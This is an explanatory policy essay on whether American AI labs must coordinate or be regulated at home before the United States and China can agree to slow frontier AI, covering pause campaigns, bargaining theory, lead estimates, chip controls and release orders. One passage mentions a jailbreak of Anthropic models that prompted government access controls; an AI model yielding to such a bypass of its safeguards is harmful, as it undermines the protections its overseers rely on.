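# Must American AI developers coordinate at home before the United States and China can agree?

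## The question of order and why it matters

The United States and China are the world's two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 many people in the American industry came to think that AI was developing too fast, chiefly because models might soon exceed anyone's ability to understand or control them. But a company or country that slows down alone expects to fall behind its rivals. The argument about whether to slow AI has therefore become, in large part, an argument about who should agree first. Some say that American developers should start by agreeing among themselves, or be bound by American law, and that an agreement with China can come later. Others reply that no limits at home will last unless China has agreed to limits too.

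### Two races, one inside the other

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, compete with rivals in their own country. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and Alibaba in China. The two countries also compete with each other for economic and military strength. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for American Progress, calls these "dual AI races".

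The race between AI labs and the race between countries both look like a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by pressing on whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had held back together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* makes this comparison for both races.

The race among American developers and the race between the United States and China differ in who can stop them. American developers can agree to limits among themselves, to the extent that they trust each other. Congress and the state legislatures can impose limits by law, and the president can do a good deal with the powers he already has. In 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. The Center for American Progress judges that the Chinese Communist Party probably believes it has its own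 labs under control. No authority can impose limits on both governments, so the two would have to agree to them, and each would then have to make its own companies comply. An American law could therefore end the race among American companies while the race with China continued, and a treaty that neither government enforced at home would end neither race.

Some writers reject the word "race" for the US-China contest. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that it has no finish line and that leads are short because knowledge leaks. DeepSeek, for example, matched the approach of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within four months. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Beijing's main AI plan is about spreading applications through the economy and doesn't mention superintelligence. If so, Beijing may be less set on reaching superintelligence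 first than Washington assumes. That could make a slowdown easier for China to accept, but it would also give China less reason to make concessions to get one.

### Four possible orders

- *Companies first:* developers agree among themselves before governments negotiate. On 12 September 2026 the four biggest American labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
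- *National rules first:* each government binds its own developers before, or without, a deal with the other. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal power to block dangerous deployments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) relates.
- *Treaty first:* restraint at home begins only once the United States and China have agreed on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft of what they might sign.
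- *Parallel tracks:* the parties work out domestic and international arrangements at the same time, each conditional on the other. The Center for American Progress proposed a loose version, a working group in which both governments would compare the tests and restrictions they already use at home.

Few real proposals strictly follow one order. The draft treaty includes a staged plan that starts from the world as it is. The September statements appear to put companies first, but Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the executives' proposals depend on cooperation among the executives and, to an extent, on government regulation.

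### What "must" can mean

The claim that American developers *must* coordinate before the two countries can agree has at least three readings, and people switch between them without noticing. It may mean that governments cannot carry out a treaty without control over their own developers, that they cannot begin talks without that control, or only that having it makes talks easier.

It is close to a truism that the United States can't carry out a treaty limiting what companies train or release unless it can make its own companies comply. A president's promise that no American company will train a model above a certain size is empty if the president has no means of stopping one. But those means only need to exist by the time the promise takes effect, not when talks open. Negotiators can agree that each side will pass a law before the treaty takes effect, and the agreement may be the reason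 the law passes.

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a similar case, the Bonn economic summit of 1978. Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980, while Congress was blocking his energy programme. In return, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of its national product, and Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth. The Germans and the Japanese enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on his. In April 1979 he decided to lift the controls gradually by administrative means, and supporters and opponents of the decision agreed that the promise made in Bonn had been instrumental. The domestic action therefore came after the international deal, and partly because of it. This was easier than an AI treaty would be, because the parties were allies and Carter had a way around Congress.

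In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human, not an AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) takes this accord as its starting point. Neither president had to bind an AI developer first. The evidence is thin, since the promise concerned the two governments' own arsenals and placed no requirements on companies, but it is enough to refute the claim that the two countries cannot talk about AI until their developers are under control. Talks can also start with a smaller goal than an agreement. MacCarthy, in *How the US and China Can Step Back*, suggests opening with an exchange of information about risks and how to assess them.

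One side could still refuse to talk until the other controls its own AI developers. Before a dialogue planned for September 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers read as Beijing's terms. One was that Washington first prove its rules "equally effective against its own companies". The Center for American Progress replied that the United States had already mostly done so, citing state attorneys general's investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. In any case, the demand is a bargaining position that Beijing can drop if it wants a deal.

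### Two tables and the win-set

Putnam drew on Bonn and similar cases to develop a general model he called the *two-level game*. A national leader negotiates with foreign counterparts at an international table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at a domestic one, and a deal has to pass at both. Putnam calls passing at home ratification, which need not involve a vote. For example, if a government agrees on austerity with the International Monetary Fund and the country's trade unions then refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed.

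Frontier developers fit that description rather well. They have the staff, the models, and money for politics. Transformer reports that a fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates.

A country's *win-set* is the set of all possible international agreements that would gain the necessary support at home if the only alternative were no agreement. Two countries can make a treaty only where their win-sets overlap. Suppose every possible AI deal falls on a scale from 0 (best for China) to 100 (best for the United States). If Beijing can get any deal up to 70 accepted at home, and Washington any deal from 40 up, the feasible deals run from 40 to 70.

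Larger win-sets make an overlap more likely. They also reduce the risk of what Putnam calls *involuntary defection*, in which a leader intends to keep a promise but cannot deliver. The negotiators at Bonn worried more about this than about cheating. It is a particular problem for the United States, because a third of the Senate plus one can block a treaty, and this has made its partners wary.

On this account, agreement among American developers, or a law that already binds them, helps a treaty to the extent that it widens the American win-set or makes an American promise easier to believe. But settling matters at home can also narrow the win-set, as an example from Putnam, adapted here for AI, shows. Suppose there are two possible deals, a joint cap on training and a joint regime of safety testing. Of the people whose support counts, 45 percent want the cap and would rather have no deal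 than the testing. Another 45 percent want the testing and would rather have no deal than the cap. The remaining 10 percent like testing best, the cap next and no deal least. Against no deal, either proposal wins with 55 percent. But if the country chooses between the two before any talks, testing beats the cap by 55 to 45, and if that result binds the negotiator, the negotiator can no longer agree to the cap. If Beijing would have signed only the cap, both countries lose a treaty they would have ratified.

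A divided country can be easier to deal with than a united one. Putnam cites Henry Kissinger's related observation that governments grow reluctant to risk "a hard-won domestic consensus" in an international forum.

### Tied hands

A small win-set can also strengthen a negotiator's position, however. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. His example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. If the seller knows about the bet, the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house. A government can bind itself in the same way through its legislature. When the law fixes the negotiators' position and Congress will not meet in time to change it, foreign governments can see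 that pressing for more is useless.

If Congress raises the minimum it will accept from 40 to 60 on the scale used above, the feasible deals shrink to those between 60 and 70, all of them good for the United States. If Congress raises the minimum to 80, no deal is possible. Schelling also warned that both sides may commit themselves to positions that cannot be reconciled.

The win-set argument favours leaving the terms open at home until it is clear what the other side could accept, while Schelling's argument favours settling them early and in public. Which advice is better depends partly on what each side knows. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, modelled negotiators who both face constraints at home. The side with the much tighter constraint gets the better deal, as Schelling would expect, but the opposite can happen when information is incomplete.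 Washington and Beijing are not well informed about each other's internal politics, so neither can count on constraints at home to win it a better deal.

Schelling's idea of tying a negotiator's hands supports acting at home first if the law forbids American concessions unless China makes equal ones. It doesn't support a law that slows American developers whatever China does, because such a law makes the concession in advance. A *conditional pause*, a promise to stop or slow if the others verifiably do the same, is attractive partly because it avoids this problem.

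### The case for leaving China until later, and the case against

A handful of American companies can meet in one room, and they fall under a single legal system whose courts and regulators can hold them to what they decide. Once the companies are under control, an American promise to Beijing becomes credible. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted by the Center for American Progress, thinks that honestly showing what the United States observes and how it responds would be "a huge way to influence China".

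Some rules at home are also cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety testing might add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model. That estimate supports testing rules but is little help in judging a slowdown, which would lose American labs time. *America First* claims that if American labs slow down, Chinese labs that depend on American models for their progress may be unable to overtake them.

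Pessimism about Beijing can also be a reason to coordinate at home first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments as low. Anyone who accepts that assessment but still wants restraint has little reason to wait for a treaty.

However, the American lead is short, and a long pause at home might use it up. A pause could also affect what the United States has to bargain with. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use a threat, which they call throttling, to get a mutual deal. A slowdown at home need not remove that threat, but it would mean the United States could no longer offer to slow down in return, which may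 be what Beijing most wants.

As long as China remains outside an agreement, opponents of almost any American rule can also cite China as a reason to reject it. In 2024, according to Transformer, a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A treaty would remove this argument, but it might not end the opposition, because the campaign against SB 1047 used the argument even against safety tests, the kind of rule that burdens developers least.

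Past attempts to restrain a dangerous technology, along with the AI proposals and events of 2024 to 2026, offer some evidence on which of these considerations matters most. The same questions apply to each case. What had the parties settled at home, and whom did it bind? What did they settle abroad, and which came first? Did the order affect the outcome, or would the same interests have produced or wrecked the agreement in any order?

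## Companies first: the conditional pause and the argument from chips

Those who want American companies to go first give two different reasons why China can wait. Campaigners for a conditional pause ask each company to promise to pause if its rivals agree to do the same. They expect governments to follow, and they need China to join eventually. Amodei has argued that American companies can settle the pace among themselves if the United States stops selling advanced chips to China, an argument that depends on China staying behind.

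### The campaign

On 5 September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who now makes films and interviews about the subject, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He was following Guido Reichstadter, who was already on hunger strike outside Anthropic. Trazzi's open letter asked only that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, state publicly that the lab would halt frontier development "if all the other major AI companies in the West and China" did so too (Waite, 2025, *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*). A shorter version he posted on X left out the words about the West and China. He told Waite he had looked for something Hassabis might agree to within weeks, as a first step towards a halt ideally enforced by an international agreement.

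The campaign then moved to San Francisco, where protesters marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI on 21 March 2026. The organisers, Stop The AI Race (2026), asked each chief executive to promise to stop if every other lab in the world credibly stopped, with independent auditors checking. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of protesters, while the organisers' event page lists 189 attendees. Protesters marched again on 11 July, from OpenAI to Anthropic, and the pause they sought still depended on "every other major lab in the world" pausing. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, estimated that crowd in the low hundreds and said he joined because the demand was simple.

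The pause proposed in Trazzi's letter and at both San Francisco marches was conditional on Chinese labs stopping too. If every American developer promised to pause on these terms but DeepSeek refused to stop, nobody would have to pause. The campaign is domestic only in that it addresses its demand to companies in London and San Francisco.

David Krueger, a keynote speaker at the protests, has set out a sequence in which company leaders agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China agree to one, and then the pause becomes international. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes this sequence along with Krueger's remark that the United States does not pause alone at any step. He says he concentrates on America because China "has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating".

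If the companies' condition for pausing includes Chinese labs, Krueger's first step produces only promises, because the condition can't be met before the second step. If it leaves Chinese labs out, the first step is an American pause without China, which he says he doesn't want. So the sequence only makes sense as an order of commitments, with the actual slowing coming later. Those commitments could still be useful, because a company that has publicly accepted the terms of a pause will find it harder to lobby against a treaty on those terms. This widens what Putnam calls the American win-set.

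*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the same device to employees. Each signatory would leave capabilities work for a set number of months once enough colleagues at every frontier lab had signed. A website would publish a running total for each lab without naming it, and would keep signatories' names secret until the threshold was reached. The provisional list of labs includes Alibaba and DeepSeek. Because the threshold applies to each lab separately, too few signatures at any one lab would stop the pledge from taking effect. Chinese researchers might face consequences worse than losing their jobs, and the proposal leaves open whether a version without them would be useful.

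### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

The campaigners got part of their answer in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, but he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange and a comment by the journalist Robert Wright, who thought this was easy to say because nobody expects all the others to agree soon. The same is true of any conditional promise whose condition is unlikely to be met. Trazzi had chosen the demand partly because it was easy to meet.

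Hassabis also appeared on a panel with Amodei, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require some coordination. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human, was five to ten years away. Amodei thought it might take one or two years, but said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei he could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. But if the United States would "just not sell the chips", he said, the contest would be "a question of competition between me and Demis", which he was very confident the two of them could work out.

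This is the purest form of the companies-first order, since it needs nothing from Beijing. It makes two large assumptions: that a lack of chips would hold Chinese labs back far enough and for long enough, and that Amodei and Hassabis speak for the American frontier, which also includes OpenAI, Meta and xAI. A commenter on the researchers' pledge estimated in 2026 that the best models from Meta and xAI were two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people at xAI to take part. An American company that is five months behind can ruin a pause as surely as a Chinese one can, though it is at least subject to American law.

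Hassabis did not say that chip controls would be enough. By July 2026 he had moved towards starting with domestic measures. Semafor reports that he called for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown.

Anthropic's position became more international in the five months after Amodei described the problem as one between himself and Hassabis. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published an essay on AI that builds its own successors. If systems existed to verify what others were doing, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is close to what the marchers wanted, although an expectation is weaker than a promise. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*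 (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's conditions for a meaningful pause, one of which is that the labs be "in multiple countries".

### The compute figures

Anthropic has long focused on controlling access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The company made its fullest case in *2028* (Anthropic, May 2026), a policy paper that describes two possible futures.

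The paper cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that America will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions. Yet the paper puts the best American models only "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed this close, despite having far less computing power, through talent and two workarounds. One is gaining access to American chips by smuggling them or renting data centres abroad. The other is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a better one, in this case through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

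If Washington closes both routes, Anthropic thinks it may be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its good scenario, China would not have the equivalent of a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. In its bad scenario, Chinese labs remain a few months behind, which puts pressure on companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate.

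All this supports the first half of what Amodei said at Davos, that chips could take China out of the contest for a while. The recommendations are to close the loopholes in chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. They leave out the second half, in which American companies use the time to slow down. Companies with a longer lead would lose less by slowing down, but they could still choose not to.

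### A game between two firms

A simple game can show how much depends on China staying behind. Suppose two American firms can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 4, because they avoid accidents and still share the market. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the slower firm gets nothing.

Without competition from China, neither firm gains by breaking a slowdown, since a firm gets 4 by keeping to it and 3 by breaking it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation holds once each player is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

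Now suppose that slowing together is worth only 1 to each firm if China catches up during the slowdown. Call the chance that China stays behind *p*. Slowing together is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average. A firm would prefer that to the 3 it could get by racing alone only if *p* is at least two thirds.

When *p* is between one third and two thirds, both firms would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would do better still by racing while the other slows. At *p* = 0.5, for instance, the firms get 2.5 if both slow and 2 if both race. An informal understanding between chief executives would therefore collapse, and only an enforceable rule would hold. Below one third, the firms prefer to race even if someone could bind them both to a slowdown.

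Chip controls and domestic law can therefore partly substitute for each other. Controls raise the chance that China stays behind, while a law that binds both firms lowers the chance they need to justify slowing down from two thirds to one third. Verification also matters, because at *p* = 0.8 a firm should slow only if it is at least 83 percent sure that its rival will too. If the pause included the Chinese labs and they kept to it, that figure would fall to 67 percent.

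The payoffs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. Someone who believes that racing could end in catastrophe will value racing alone at less than 3. If they value it at 2, a one-in-three chance that China stays behind is enough to justify slowing. So two executives who agree about China may still disagree about slowing, because one of them is more frightened of the technology.

### How long a lead lasts

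The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that in July 2026 the economist Christian Catalini questioned whether China would have any reason to hold back while American labs slowed down. If it doesn't hold back, how long the American labs can slow down without losing first place depends on their lead and the two sides' speeds. Let *L* be the lead in months, *f* the follower's speed and *s* the leader's speed after slowing, where 1 is the normal speed of frontier progress. The gap shrinks by *f* − *s* months each month, so the lead lasts *L*/(*f* − *s*) months.

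If the leader slows to half speed while the follower continues at full speed, a six-month lead lasts 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12 months, and a three-month lead lasts six. If the leader stops altogether, a six-month lead lasts six months. No one would plan to use up the whole lead, however. A country that started six months ahead and insisted on staying three months ahead could run at half speed for only six months.

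Amodei wished at Davos for a much greater slowdown than half speed. To spread one or two years of progress over five or ten, the leader would have to run at a fifth of its normal speed. A six-month lead would then last seven and a half months, and even the 24-month lead at the top of Anthropic's range would last only two and a half years. For a six-month lead to last five years, chip controls would have to slow China to 30 percent of its normal speed.

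More modest aims look better. If controls cut the follower to three-quarters speed and the leader runs at half speed, a six-month lead lasts 24 months. But waiting for a longer lead before slowing would be a mistake. With the leader at full speed and the follower still at three-quarters speed, the lead grows by a quarter of a month each month, so going from six months to twelve takes two years. By then, if Amodei's guess about timing is right, the AI he wanted more time to prepare for would probably exist.

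### Estimates of the lead

The arithmetic is only as good as the value of *L*, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of three or four.

The longest recent estimate of China's lag comes from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, and put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek's technical report gave better results than CAISI's private tests. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model to date, so its estimate predates Kimi K3, the larger model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

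Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports, citing Mozilla, that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are four months behind the US frontier. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening export controls.

Other estimates are in percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent by October. These figures show the direction of change but cannot go into the formula. A six-point gap is six months if the best score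 rises by one point a month, but two months if it rises by three. Scores also bunch together as the leaders approach the top of a test, so the gap shrinks even if the follower is no closer in ability.

Even when estimates all give the gap between American and Chinese models in months, they depend on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, written after Kimi K3 appeared, distinguishes two measures. The first is the gap at a given moment, reported as a range between an underestimate and an overestimate, and it jumps whenever either side releases a model. The second fits a trend to each side's past releases, which smooths out the jumps but can hide a real change of pace. A single strong release like Kimi K3 would move the first measure much more than the second.

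Comparisons of released models may also understate the American lead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, only to selected partners. If American labs keep more of their best work private, the gap between the two countries' released models will close faster than the gap between their best models.

Applied to the formula, with the follower at full speed, the estimates in months give very different amounts of time:

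| Estimate | Lead in months | Lasts at half speed | Lasts if American labs stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in The Decoder | 8 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 4 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Graylin | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Anthropic's target | 12 to 24 | 24 to 48 months | 12 to 24 months |

By every current estimate, American labs could slow down long enough to do a serious piece of safety research or hold a round of negotiations, but not for the several years Amodei wanted.

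### If China is a fast follower

All of these results assume that Chinese labs keep their speed when American labs slow, but they may not. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American labs slowed. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models to do research.

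To include this in the formula, let *h* be the share of Chinese progress that is homegrown, and suppose the rest rises and falls with the speed of American labs. The follower's speed is then *h* + (1 − *h*)*s*, and the lead lasts *L*/(*h*(1 − *s*)) months. A six-month lead at half speed lasts 12 months if all Chinese progress is homegrown, as before, 24 months if half is, and 48 months if a quarter is.

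Nobody has measured *h*. In September 2026 American federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said that such training was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data. Graylin doubts that most Chinese advances are copies, given that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. He adds that nearly all labs distil from their own models and from each other's. *America First* suggests, hopefully, that pacing American labs would be nearly enough, but it describes the idea as speculation and calls for measurements of how much each foreign release depends on public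 American models.

The formula also favors the leader too much in one respect, because it assumes that copying slows when the leader slows. A lab can keep learning from a finished American model after its maker has stopped work, and a leader that has stopped is easier to catch. Dependence on American models might therefore do little to stop Chinese labs from catching up. It would make it harder for them to pull ahead, since they would then have only their homegrown speed. If that speed is 0.4 and American labs are still moving at 0.5, the Chinese labs never get ahead.

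The fast-follower argument is more reassuring to policymakers who fear defeat than to those who want to keep a lead, so those who can accept parity have more room to slow down. The argument also suggests a less burdensome measure than a pause, which is to make American models harder to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

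### Chips and Beijing's willingness to deal

Chip controls may lengthen the American lead and still make an agreement harder to reach. Graylin accepts that restrictions have limited Chinese chipmakers in the near term, but he argues that they have also sped up the development of domestic alternatives. He puts these one or two generations behind the best Western products. As the two industries separate, he expects China to depend less on the United States and Washington to have less leverage in later negotiations. He also notes that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing required its companies to get approval before buying any, and remarks by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that none had been sold. If Beijing is keeping the chips out, an American refusal to sell them changes less than Amodei supposed, and smuggling and rented data centres matter more.

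Anthropic sees little evidence that China's own chips will challenge American leadership, and notes that executives at top Chinese labs name the shortage of computing power as a chief constraint. The ChinAI newsletter's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* harshly criticizes the company's certainty, and lists "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence" among the marks of dogma. Anthropic seems to have the better case on supply over the next two years, because even Graylin concedes the near-term effect. Graylin's case is more plausible over ten years, but few people who want to slow AI now are planning to wait that long.

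The harder problem is political. Anthropic says that safety talks with China will go best when the United States has a large advantage, and it describes a lead as a prerequisite for getting "favorable terms". Chinese officials can read these statements too. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, then Chinese officials will see an American slowdown combined with chip controls as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. That would make Krueger's second step, an agreement between the two governments, harder to achieve. Amodei's argument doesn't include a second step, but by the arithmetic above it will need one, because at a fifth of normal speed almost any lead runs out within a few years.

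Washington could reduce the damage by saying in advance which controls it would relax, and when, if China joined. Neither Amodei's remarks on the panel nor the recommendations in Anthropic's paper include such an offer.

### Whether companies will move without a government

Companies-first proposals also assume that the companies will act. When employees of the leading labs asked Washington in July 2026 for a way to slow down, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "They could just stop." But according to the experts in Fortune (2026), no company can credibly slow down on its own, so the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying that a slowdown is real and holding everyone to the same rules at the same time.

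The record so far supports them. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous, which Stop The AI Race complained about before the March protest. The Center for American Progress thinks key groups may not engage with pacing at all until the American or Chinese government treats it as a priority, or at least a possibility.

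American antitrust law is another obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement among competitors to limit output without asking whether it had a good purpose. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products. Felstead doubts that safety would be a defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

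The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers pause related work once notified. They resume after putting adequate safety measures in place. Felstead compares several versions. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also no assurance that anyone else will stop. A formal agreement gives that assurance but carries the greatest risk. As a middle option, each lab could sign a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses, which would be easier to defend than a formal agreement. The features that would make a pause work (commitments, notification, verification and penalties) are also the evidence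 a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

The promise the marchers asked for is less risky as long as each chief executive makes it separately and nobody acts on it. The risk increases when the companies work out the details together.

Scenario writers who have thought about the problem at length give governments the main role. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the American government merges the country's leading AI projects before it makes a deal with China. Domestic coordination comes first, but the companies do not choose it. Like chip controls in Amodei's argument, the merger allows the United States to take more care and stay ahead, in this case by concentrating enough computing power in one project. In the group's 2026 sequel, *AI 2040*, decisive action by both governments delays superintelligence from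 2030 to 2040. tilmanr and Schaeffer call the fallback in which no deal with China is possible and American companies pace themselves anyway "Domestic-first Plan A".

Felstead's cleanest solution to the antitrust problem is for Congress to pass a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. That would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In the two-firm game, such a law would also make a slowdown possible at odds of one in three instead of two in three. He thinks it is the least likely remedy in the near term.

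## National rules first: American release controls and Chinese safety commitments

Congress has yet to pass a law like the one Felstead wants, but both governments already restrict their own AI developers. Neither adopted its rules in exchange for anything from the other. These rules show how much a country will restrict its developers without a treaty, and at what stage of a model's life cycle.

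### The June order and its unpublished framework

The main American measure is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". Developers and officials would choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

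Even this was more than Trump had wanted in May, when he cancelled the signing of an earlier version. According to PBS, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the June text a scaled-back version of that draft.

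Officials described the finished framework to the leading companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), on the state news agency's site 新华网 (Xinhua), the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. Companies and officials may disagree about which models those are. Some industry representatives thought it would be risky to skip the review, even if it was voluntary.

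At the same meeting, officials said that Chinese open-weight models would not have to take the tests. The Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), relays Bloomberg's account and calls the decision a setback for Amodei, who had wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Nearly the whole American technology industry, including Nvidia, had opposed him. The Center for American Progress points out that, as a result, Chinese models face far fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones do.

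The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's release on 1 September. Writing on its behalf, Allen (2026) complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government set up the process "without any legislation or legal authority of any kind". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. One is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 are messages telling AI labs which partners could have early access to a covered model. The first message is dated 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished.

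### Release controls in June and July

The government had already shown that it could compel AI developers to restrict access to their models. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to turn both models off for every customer to comply.

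Officials worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow one, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still supported letting the government block unsafe models, provided that a law set out a fair and transparent process.

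The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The company said it hoped this might offer "the beginning of a template for effective global coordination" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

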